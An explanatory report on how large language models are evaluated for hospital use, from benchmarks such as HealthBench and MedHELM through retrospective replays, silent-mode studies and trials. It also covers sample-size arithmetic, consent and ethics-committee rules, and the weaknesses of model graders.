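# Testing large language models in hospitals: why real-world feedback is hard to obtain and what ethical barriers stand in the way

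## What testing on patients involves

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes documents in ordinary language. Hospitals use LLMs to write up consultations, summarise records, draft replies to patients and advise clinicians. Most of what researchers know about how well the models do this work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule that a laboratory can run without patients. Learning how a model performs in a hospital is slower and costs more. It requires patients' data or time, clinicians to check the output and, for many kinds of study, approval from an ethics committee and consent from each patient who takes part.

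### What hospitals use the models for

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates, from a 2025 survey answered by 2,203 hospitals, that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, the family of systems that includes LLMs. Some of these systems are built into the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' notes, results and orders. The share of hospitals using these built-in systems roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), to 61% in the 2025 survey.

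The most common use was note-taking, with 73% of hospitals using software that records consultations and drafts the clinical note. Hospitals also used AI to write messages to patients (42%), write discharge summaries (34%) and summarise a patient's chart when one nurse hands over to another (33%). About a third had a chatbot that talks with patients directly. More than half (54%) reported clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a clinician on diagnosis or treatment, but that category also includes older predictive programs that contain no language model. A hospital counts as a user even if only one clinic has the tool, so the number of patients affected cannot be worked out from these percentages.

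These tasks differ in how much the output is checked before it can affect a patient. Doctors are supposed to read a draft note before signing it, but no one checks a chatbot's answer before the patient reads it.

### What counts as feedback

Real-world feedback is information from actual use on how a system performed. The easiest kind to collect is a rating given with a click. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes a record-based assistant that lets clinicians press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon under each response and add a comment. Such a rating records whether the user was satisfied, not whether the answer was right. A clinician may reject a correct summary because it is too long, or accept a fluent one that contains a hallucination, a statement that the source material does not support.

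Surveys can reveal more about how people work, but they depend on memory and on who chooses to reply. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, for example, used anonymous questionnaires to evaluate a two-month pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise. Usage logs avoid these problems. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* compared drafts with the messages that 100 physicians sent. The physicians used the draft in 58% of replies, but these replies took 153 seconds, compared with 157 for those written from scratch, a difference well within chance.

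Ratings, surveys and logs provide process measures of the care given, such as the quality of a note or the time a reply takes. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient's health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, the outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Patients care about outcomes, but outcomes are much harder to collect because someone has to find the patient again. They are also hard to attribute to the software because most patients do well or badly for other reasons.

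### The ladder of evidence

Researchers usually test medical AI in stages, each closer to real care. The stages vary. The SALIENT framework, which *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* applies to warning systems for severe infection, starts with defining the problem, then moves to tests on past records, a silent trial, a pilot, and finally a large trial or roll-out. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a check on data from other places and later dates, and ends with surveillance after deployment. Both schemes suit predictive models, which developers build from hospital records. Developers train language models mostly on general text, so testing starts at an earlier stage, with benchmarks and simulated patients.

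A program that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's own doctor what happened in hospital, can illustrate all seven rungs.

In a **benchmark**, developers give the program a fixed set of invented or anonymised cases and score its letters against a marking scheme. OpenAI's HealthBench does something similar with written health conversations. A benchmark can show that a model has the necessary knowledge, and it makes models easy to compare. It puts no patient at risk, but it cannot show how doctors use the letters in practice, for example at the end of a night shift.

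**Simulated patients** are played by actors, volunteers or a second computer program. This stage matters most for conversational systems because it can show whether the model asks for missing information and whether a layperson understands its reply. For the discharge program, a volunteer might read the letter and then explain what to do at home. No one's treatment depends on the result, but the test can only reveal problems that the script's writers anticipated.

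**Past records.** The program now writes letters for real patients who went home months ago, and reviewers compare them with the letters the doctors wrote. This is harder than working from a tidy case because real charts contain abbreviations, copied errors and contradictory notes. The risk to patients is a loss of privacy. The evaluation is also limited because the records include only the medical tests that doctors chose to order, and the program cannot request more.

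In **silent mode**, the program runs on patients currently in the hospital, but the staff caring for them do not see its output. This tests the program on current patients and software, with data missing as it would be in real use. The main risk is still to privacy, since a wrong letter that nobody reads does not affect anyone's care. But because clinicians never see the letter, researchers cannot learn how they would respond to it.

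In a **supervised pilot**, a small group of doctors reviews the drafts and corrects them before they go out. This is the first stage at which an error can reach a patient. The pilot can show whether the tool fits into the working day, and it can expose automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Unexpected problems at this stage often have little to do with the model. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an image-reading system for diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past data but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting spoiled the photographs and slow internet connections made the system time out. A pilot measures how the doctor and the program perform together, so its results do not carry over to the program working alone.

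In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to use the program or not. Because chance alone determines the groups, a difference in outcomes too large to be due to chance is evidence that the program caused it. Patients in the program's group risk being harmed by its errors, while those in the comparison group miss any benefit.

**Monitoring in routine use.** Once every ward has the program, the hospital tracks errors, complaints and changes over time. This is the only stage with enough patients to reveal rare harms, and the only one at which a hospital can notice that a software update has made the letters worse. Everyone the hospital treats is exposed to the program, and there is usually no comparison group.

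Testing therefore begins to involve real people's private information when it uses past records, and begins to affect patients' treatment in the supervised pilot.

### Why trials need so many patients

The randomized rung is expensive mainly because serious bad outcomes are uncommon. In the Kenyan trial treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups. Suppose that a better tool could cut failures from 2% to 1.5%, a quarter fewer. The usual formula for the number of patients in each group is

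n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With these rates n comes to about 10,800, or nearly 22,000 patients in all.

Trials of clinicians' software need even more patients. If a doctor uses the program for one patient and not for the next, what they learn from the first carries over to the second. Researchers therefore often use cluster randomization, which assigns whole groups by chance, such as all patients of one clinician. But patients of the same clinician resemble each other, so each one adds less information. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures the resemblance. The Kenyan trial had 9,691 patients under 103 clinicians, about 94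 each. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the factor would be 1.93 and the hypothetical trial would need some 42,000 patients.

A process measure needs a much smaller sample. By the same formula, detecting a fall in the share of notes with an error from 30% to 20% takes about 290 notes per group. This is a large part of the reason studies report on notes much more often than on patients' health.

### Consent, committees and equipoise

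Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after being told its purpose and risks. The Common Rule, a US regulation, sets the requirements for consent in research that federal agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires investigators to explain how long the study lasts, which procedures are experimental, what the foreseeable risks and benefits are, what alternatives exist and how far the records will stay confidential. They must also tell patients that they can refuse or leave at any time without losing any care. Foreseeable risks are hard to list for a language model because its errors vary with the wording of a request. The rule allows for this by requiring the form, where appropriate, to warn that some risks are unforeseeable.

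Asking for consent takes staff time and can affect the study's results. Patients who are confused, very ill or wary of AI are less likely to consent, so the participants may differ from the patients the hospital later uses the system on.

An ethics committee must approve research on people. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board (IRB). Under the Common Rule, an IRB can approve a study, demand changes, reject it or stop it after it has begun. Its members check that the risks are as low as sound design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits and the knowledge gained, that subjects are chosen fairly and that the plan protects privacy. When weighing risks, they consider only those of the study itself, not the possible long-range effects of applying its results, such as effects on public policy.

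The level of review depends on the study's risk. One experienced board member can review a study alone if it falls into a listed category and poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or a routine examination. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* places most silent-mode studies in this expedited group. A board can also waive consent under four conditions, set out in HHS guidance that predates the 2018 revision but still reflects the department's general view: the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm patients' rights or welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver and, where appropriate, patients receive further information afterwards.

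Randomizing patients also seems to conflict with a doctor's duty to give each patient the best available care. The usual answer is equipoise, real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. Benjamin Freedman, who proposed clinical equipoise in 1987, argued that the uncertainty should be judged across the profession as a whole, so a doctor who suspects one arm is better can still enrol patients in good conscience. Equipoise can end partway through a trial if early results clearly favour one arm.

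High benchmark scores may persuade some clinicians that withholding a language model is wrong, while known hallucinations persuade others that using it is wrong. This disagreement creates the uncertainty that justifies a trial. But a trial tests one version of one model, and Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows* that newer models often appear before anyone has deployed or evaluated the old ones. By the time the results arrive, experts may be uncertain about a newer model that the trial did not test.

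### Research or quality improvement

All these protections depend on whether a project is classified as research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A quality improvement project, which aims to improve a provider's own care, often needs neither committee review nor consent under research rules. According to HHS, intending to publish does not by itself make a project research, because people publish accounts of many activities that are not research.

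*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* describes a pilot of note-taking software with 18 clinicians and 103 patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. Because the pilot aimed to gather feedback on the tool and improve its roll-out at that institution, it met the review board's definition of quality improvement and did not need the board's approval. The clinicians still asked each patient for verbal consent at the start of the visit because the hospital's care policy required it.

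*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a study at a German hospital, counts as research. Before specialists met to discuss cancer patients' treatment, investigators entered the patients' registration details into two language models running on the hospital's own computers. They wanted to learn whether such models could support these meetings at all. An ethics committee approved the study, and the patients gave informed consent.

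These two projects differ in purpose, which is a poor guide to risk and is hard to determine when the tool is new. HHS's examples of quality improvement all involve practices that are already proven or widely accepted, such as a procedure known to reduce prescription errors. Its example of a project that may count as research introduces an untested intervention and collects patients' outcomes to see whether it works. A hospital that installs a language model comes close to that description only if it carefully measures what happens to patients.

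### How little evidence comes from the upper rungs

A 2025 review by Bedi and colleagues examined 519 evaluations of language models in health care and found that 5% used data from real patient care, according to Unell and colleagues. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* reports that 95.4% of the studies in the same review measured accuracy, 15.8% looked at fairness and 4.6% looked at readiness for deployment.

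The newer count is nearly nine times as large. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025:

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
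| of which prospective randomized trials | 19 | 0.4% |

The rise from 5% to 23% may not reflect progress, because the two teams sorted different sets of studies by their own definitions, and "real patient data" includes old records as well as live care. The count of 19 trials is more reliable. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30. Chen and colleagues also found that models beat humans in 33% of 1,046 direct comparisons, and that the result depended strongly on how realistic the task was, which is a reason to doubt that benchmark scores predict performance on a ward.

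Narrower searches find even less. Artsi and colleagues searched for studies of models used in live clinical settings and, up to April 2025, found four. In one, which followed 244 patients in group therapy, the dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among those who used an AI tool than among those with standard worksheets. Another measured data extraction, which was 98.7% accurate for structured medication data and 77.1% for free text. Four is probably an undercount, since the search relied on terms such as "deployment" and "workflow integration" that many trial reports do not use. But *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review of 78 studies, also found little use in real care. Nine studies reported integration into real care, and only five included a planned check on how results differed between groups of patients.

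The trials that take place tend to be cautious. *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials* rates the risk of 114 trials with available consent forms, covering all kinds of medical AI. It classes 62 as low-risk, 49 as medium and three as high. Monitoring, the highest level of testing, is poorly documented. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many proposals for reporting channels and for withdrawing models that fail, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire the systems they already use.

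## HealthBench and MedHELM as stand-ins for patients

A medical benchmark tests a language model on written cases and scores its answers with a marking scheme, so it doesn't measure whether real patients recover. Its designers must choose the cases and decide what counts as a good answer. Early benchmarks took both from medical exams. HealthBench, from OpenAI, and MedHELM, from Stanford University, use health conversations and hospital paperwork instead. These tasks are closer to the work hospitals want a language model to do, but the answers are much harder to mark.

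### Exam questions

The usual early test was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The model reads a short case and returns a letter, which a program checks against the key. Marking costs almost nothing because nobody has to judge the answer. One question in HeadQA, a similar set, describes a six-year-old with diarrhoea and a packet of parasite eggs in the stools, and the model gets the point if it picks albendazole from a list of four drugs.

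Models have little room left to improve on this kind of test. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on MedQA has reached about 99%. Exam results also predict only some of the other skills a hospital needs. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 71 models on 1,100 exam questions and compared that ranking with rankings from other tests. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Leaving ties aside, two tests put a fraction (1 + τ) ÷ 2 of all pairs of models in the same order.

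For the six models that also had MedHELM scores, τ was 0.73, so the two tests ranked about 87% of pairs in the same order. For the eight models with HealthBench scores, τ was 0.55, or 77% of pairs. For 14 models that summarised clinical notes, τ was −0.30, so models with higher exam scores tended to write worse summaries. With so few models, this last result could be due to chance, but it does not support choosing a note-writing program by its exam scores.

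### How HealthBench marks a reply

HealthBench contains 5,000 written health conversations. The model under test reads a conversation and writes the next message. Bedi and colleagues point out that the conversations are synthetic, so the test needs no patient records. Physicians wrote a separate list of marking criteria for each conversation. Nigam Shah, the senior author of MedHELM, says in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* that there were 262 physicians from 60 countries. According to the documentation of UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, a version of the test that other laboratories can run, there are more than 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

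Each criterion, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, covers one expectation, such as a correct fact or a referral to urgent care, and carries a positive or negative number of points. A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and decides only whether it meets each criterion. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. The score of reply i is

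sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ max(wᵢⱼ, 0)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, from −10 to 10, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The top line adds up the points for every criterion met, including the negative ones. The bottom line adds up only the positive points, so a perfect reply scores 1. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with anything below 0 raised to 0, expressed as a percentage.

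Suppose a man who takes a blood thinner has been using ibuprofen for his knee. He writes that his stools have turned black and asks what he should do.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says this may be internal bleeding and needs emergency care now | +10 | met | met |
| Tells him to take no more ibuprofen | +5 | not met | met |
| Asks whether he feels dizzy or faint | +3 | not met | met |
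| Uses plain language | +2 | met | met |
| Suggests aspirin for the knee instead | −8 | not met | met |
| **Score** | | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | (20 − 8) ÷ 20 = 0.60 |

Reply A, which is short and safe, gets the same score as Reply B, which is more thorough but recommends a drug that could make the bleeding worse. A third reply that only suggested aspirin, in plain language, would score (2 − 8) ÷ 20 = −0.30. If a model earned these three scores on three conversations, its average would be 0.30. Physicians can give a dangerous error a heavy penalty, but good replies in other conversations can still offset it in the average.

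### Scores and a version for clinicians

HealthBench has two subsets, Hard, with difficult conversations, and Consensus, with criteria that at least two physicians validated. OpenAI published these scores, in per cent, when it released GPT-5 in 2025:

| Model | All conversations | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2 | 46.2 | 95.7 |

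GPT-4o's score of exactly 0 on Hard probably means that its average was negative and the formula raised it to 0. On Consensus, even the oldest model scored close to 90%, which leaves little room to tell later models apart.

A version for professional use followed in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for doctors, presents it as a fix for tests that rely on single questions and invented cases. Physicians wrote the conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, and at least three physicians settled the criteria for each one. The conversations cover advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI picked examples partly because they were difficult for its current models.

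Scores at launch were lower than on the original test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for the same model outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. Physicians who wrote their own replies scored 43.7. The physicians who wrote the test were using ChatGPT for Clinicians at the time, so some of its 11-point lead over the plain model may come from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

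### MedHELM and the work of a hospital

HealthBench resembles an advice line, while MedHELM starts from a list of hospital tasks. Bedi and colleagues drafted 98 tasks, asked 29 clinicians in 14 specialties what was missing, and ended with 121, including checking drug interactions, writing discharge notes, answering patients' messages and screening patients for trials. They grouped the tasks into five categories and 22 subcategories and assembled 35 benchmarks, with at least one for each subcategory. Seventeen of the benchmarks already existed, and 12 of the new ones draw on electronic health records.

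Each MedHELM test item combines context, such as a clinical note, with an instruction and a scoring method. In 22 of the benchmarks, each item has a fixed answer that a program can check. The other 13 require free-text answers, which a jury of three language models marks. Each juror gives an answer 1 to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and its score is the mean of the nine marks.

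The first run covered nine models from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek R1 won most often, in 66% of its head-to-head comparisons. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages by category were:

| Category | Benchmarks | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
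| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Some of the difference between MedHELM's scores for notes and letters and its scores for back-office work may come from the marking. A jury can give a mediocre letter 4 out of 5, while a database query is marked either right or wrong. The scores alone may therefore not justify starting with notes and letters and leaving the back office for later. The benchmark's 121 tasks are also thinly covered, since 15 of the 22 subcategories rely on a single benchmark.

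Stanford Health Care helped build MedHELM and supplied private data on work that no public benchmark covered, such as scheduling and sorting referrals. A hospital with such data can test a model on its own work before buying it. Bedi and colleagues list health systems first among the suite's intended users, and they compare models by price as well as quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within three percentage points of the best win rate at a lower cost, which they consider a good balance where money is short. They do not report which models Stanford Health Care later chose, for its records assistant ChatEHR or any other use, or how much the scores influenced the choice.

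### General models against clinical products

A hospital choosing a model also has to decide whether to pay for a specialised product. OpenEvidence and UpToDate sell assistants that answer doctors' questions from the medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two with general-purpose models. *Nature Medicine* published an updated version in June 2026 that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a Claude model.

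The general models outperformed the clinical tools on all three tests. On licensing-exam questions, EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports 97.4% for Gemini, 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The team used only some of HealthBench's items, so these figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

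The third test used questions that physicians had asked in the course of their work. EBGH's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* reports that twelve physicians rated the answers in random order without knowing which system had written them. The clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary that Google shows above its search results, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026). This is the most persuasive of the three results because the questions came from practice and people rated the answers. But the physicians rated only text and could not see what the doctor who asked the question then did for the patient.

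The study drew heavy criticism. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* accepted that general models may well score highly on standard benchmarks but saw "fundamental flaws" in the design and the conclusions. The reviewer objected that the models might have been trained on public test questions, that the researchers did not have equal access to all the systems, and that a single question and answer is a poor model of how doctors use these tools. The real queries partly address the first objection, but not the other two. Simon Spichak, reporting on the dispute for the medical publisher JMIR, found a more basic gap in that there is little independent evidence on whether any of these systems improves patients' health, even though OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US physicians use its product.

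### MAI-DxO and simulated diagnosis

All these tests give the model the relevant facts, whereas a doctor has to find them by asking questions and ordering medical tests that take time and money. Microsoft built a benchmark around this process, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The person or AI system being tested sees a short summary of the patient and can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model acts as gatekeeper, holding the full case and revealing a finding only if asked for it. The final score reflects both the accuracy of the diagnosis and the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

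Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, is software that has an existing language model simulate a panel of doctors. The simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the tests that are worth their price. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied an October 2026 paper in *Science*, reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that physicians without references correctly diagnosed 22%. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

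The size of the lead depends partly on whom the system was compared with. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, notes that the doctors worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. The same article reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 doing best. Microsoft's panel added a further gain, though Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that this gain was small on the emergency cases. Every one of the journal's patients had something difficult to find, so the 83% doesn't measure how often the system would look for a rare disease in someone with a common one.

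EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish anything about patients' outcomes. Microsoft's next step is a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston comparing the system's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors.

### Why developers rely on benchmarks

A benchmark puts no patient at risk, so a laboratory can test a model on a thousand simulated heart attacks and let it act without supervision in each. No ethics committee would let a model act unsupervised on a ward, and a supervised pilot might run for months without a single heart attack case.

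Benchmarks are also cheap. Bedi and colleagues estimate that running a model through all of MedHELM costs between $805 and $1,806, including the cost of running the jury. Testing all nine models cost at most $11,739. A hospital gets every model's answers to the same questions, which no trial can offer because no two patients are the same.

Speed may be the most important advantage of benchmarks, since new models appear faster than trials can finish. A developer can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out. Microsoft tested its panel with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. Repeating that comparison with patients would take a very large trial.

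### Where the scores mislead

Every good model now scores near the maximum on the exam questions and the Consensus part of HealthBench, a problem called saturation. Developers respond with harder items, as OpenAI did in HealthBench Professional. These restore the differences between models, but because the questions were chosen for their difficulty, a hospital cannot use a score of 48 to estimate how often the model will fail in routine use.

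Leakage is harder to detect. It occurs when the internet text a language model learns from includes the test questions, so the model can score well by remembering the answers. Bedi and colleagues kept 14 of their 35 datasets private, partly to prevent this and partly to protect patients, but outsiders therefore cannot check those 14 for errors. In one MedHELM benchmark, some of the reference answers contained facts from the patient's record that the tested models never received. Removing the faulty items did not change the ranking of the models.

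**Model graders** make free-text benchmarks practical, because physicians would need months to mark 5,000 replies on ten criteria each. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. In a similar test, MedHELM's jury scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the clinicians scored 0.43 for agreement with each other.

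The MedHELM check is weaker support than it sounds. It used 56 answers, and the plausible range for the jury's agreement with clinicians runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On clinical notes alone, the jury agreed with clinicians less than they agreed with each other, at 0.31 against 0.46. Clinicians also often disagree, so matching their level of agreement is a weak test. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, reached 0.44.

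*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used a language model to grade medical text. The models' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks. Such graders may give higher marks to longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, the first of two answers, or answers from related models. To reduce these biases, researchers can hide the source of each answer, shuffle the order and control the length. Bias towards related models is a particular concern when one company supplies both the grader and the leading model being tested, as OpenAI does in its own HealthBench tests.

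The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of model. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,263 items drawn from heart patients' records at a Shanghai hospital. It scored most answers twice, once for overall quality and once for how many required points each answer contained. On communication with patients, the two scores differed by 53 points out of 100, a gap rarely seen between the best and worst models on a test.

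Even a perfect grader would be applying criteria that record what physicians think a good answer contains, and no one has checked most of them against patient outcomes. Bedi and colleagues argue that HealthBench's criteria give more points to exhaustive, cautious replies. This would help explain why doctors score below the models, since a doctor who sends a patient to the emergency department in two sentences loses points for everything left out. Whether the longer reply improves care depends on whether a frightened person reads all of it.

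Physicians' opinions can also be idiosyncratic. CardioBench includes 215 ethics questions with five options each. The seven models tested averaged 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Either the models share a systematic error or the answer key reflects judgements that other experts might dispute, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### What a good score permits

Inferring a benefit for patients from a benchmark score assumes that the test resembles the clinical task and that better answers lead to better health. Most benchmark makers claim neither. The *Nature Medicine* comparison calls for independent evaluation in real settings before such tools enter clinics. CardioBench is intended for comparing models, analysing errors and setting research priorities, but not for autonomous clinical decisions.

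*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is designed around that restriction. It tests how well a model can do the job of a nurse or doctor who explains to a departing patient which medicines to take and when to come back. A second model plays the patient, with a diagnosis and medicines taken from one of 320 anonymised real hospital cases. Each simulated patient is also assigned a level of education, health literacy and memory reliability, and one of five personalities, such as anxious or distrustful. A third model monitors the simulated patient and corrects it if it departs from its assigned character.

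After the conversation, the researchers remove the medical details from the simulated patient's instructions and ask it six questions about its care, which it can then answer only from what the educator told it. Another model marks these answers, checks which topics the educator covered, and looks for unsafe statements. Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients to judge how realistic they were.

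The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, covered 70% of the required topics, and its patients scored 72% on the questions. General impressions were far better, with all the GPT-5 models scoring at least 4.87 out of 5 for responsiveness, clarity and clinical relevance. A reviewer who only read the transcripts might have passed a model that left out nearly a third of what the patient needed to hear. Anxious and distrustful patients understood less, whichever model they used.

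A low score gives a hospital good reason to stop, because a model that cannot teach a cooperative simulated patient is unlikely to do better with a tired, hurried real one. A high score justifies much less, because the simulated patient's memory is itself a guess about how people remember. Jang and colleagues call the comprehension score a proxy, not a measure of what real patients learn. In their view, strong performance shows that a model is ready for evaluation with people, "not for educating patients in practice".

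## Testing on real records without affecting care

Researchers have two ways to test a language model on real patients' charts without changing anyone's treatment. They can run the model on past records and compare its answers with what the doctors eventually found, or they can run it on current patients in silent mode, with its output hidden from staff. Both methods need access to private records. Silent mode also raises an ethical problem, because the hidden output may contain a correct warning about a patient who could still be treated.

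### Replaying cases one test at a time

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, replayed real cases to a model, which had to ask for the facts, as in Microsoft's simulated cases. They took the cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from almost 300,000 patients who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They chose 2,400 patients with acute abdominal pain whose final diagnosis was appendicitis (957), an inflamed gallbladder (648), pancreatitis (538) or diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall (257).

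The team first had to remove the diagnosis from the records so they could be used as a test. They dropped patients whose opening history named the disease, kept only the "findings" part of each scan report because the conclusions often gave the diagnosis, and blanked out any remaining mentions. The model starts with the patient's history of the illness. It can then request a physical examination, a blood test or a scan, and a program looks up the result in the record. If the hospital never ran a particular test, the program has to reject the request. The model can keep making requests until it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

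| Model | Accuracy with all facts supplied | Accuracy when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Four hospital doctors also diagnosed 80 of the cases with all the facts supplied, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower. WizardLM asked for a physical examination in only 64% of cases, although the guidelines for all four diseases call for one. Given a blood result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of low values as low. Reordering the information changed its accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points.

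These models date from 2023, so their scores are out of date. The more useful result is that models scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to gather the facts themselves, a drop that a test cannot detect if it supplies those facts. A newer study using MIMIC-IV, *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), found a related weakness in how models revise their judgement as the evidence about a patient changes.

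The replay was still easier in one respect than diagnosing patients in an emergency department. Hager and colleagues chose patients by their final diagnosis, so everyone had one of four diseases. Abdominal pain has many other causes, and some patients who arrive with it have nothing serious.

### Emergency cases at Beth Israel Deaconess

A later study at the same hospital drew its cases at random. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, with two experienced physicians on 76 emergency patients. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the team drew 80 cases from a two-week period, all of them patients the hospital later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive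 care. The team could not retrieve the data for one case, and the published analysis uses 76.

The team cut each record off at three points, producing three versions. The first, from triage, held little more than the nurse's note, the main complaint and the vital signs. The second added the emergency doctor's history, examination and reasoning, along with test results. The third added the notes from admission. At each point, the model and both physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses, using only the text available by then.

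Two other physicians had read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the true diagnosis. They then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. A separate language model had rewritten all the lists in the same style to hide their source. When asked whether a list came from a person or a machine, one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. The table shows the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it.

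| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages.

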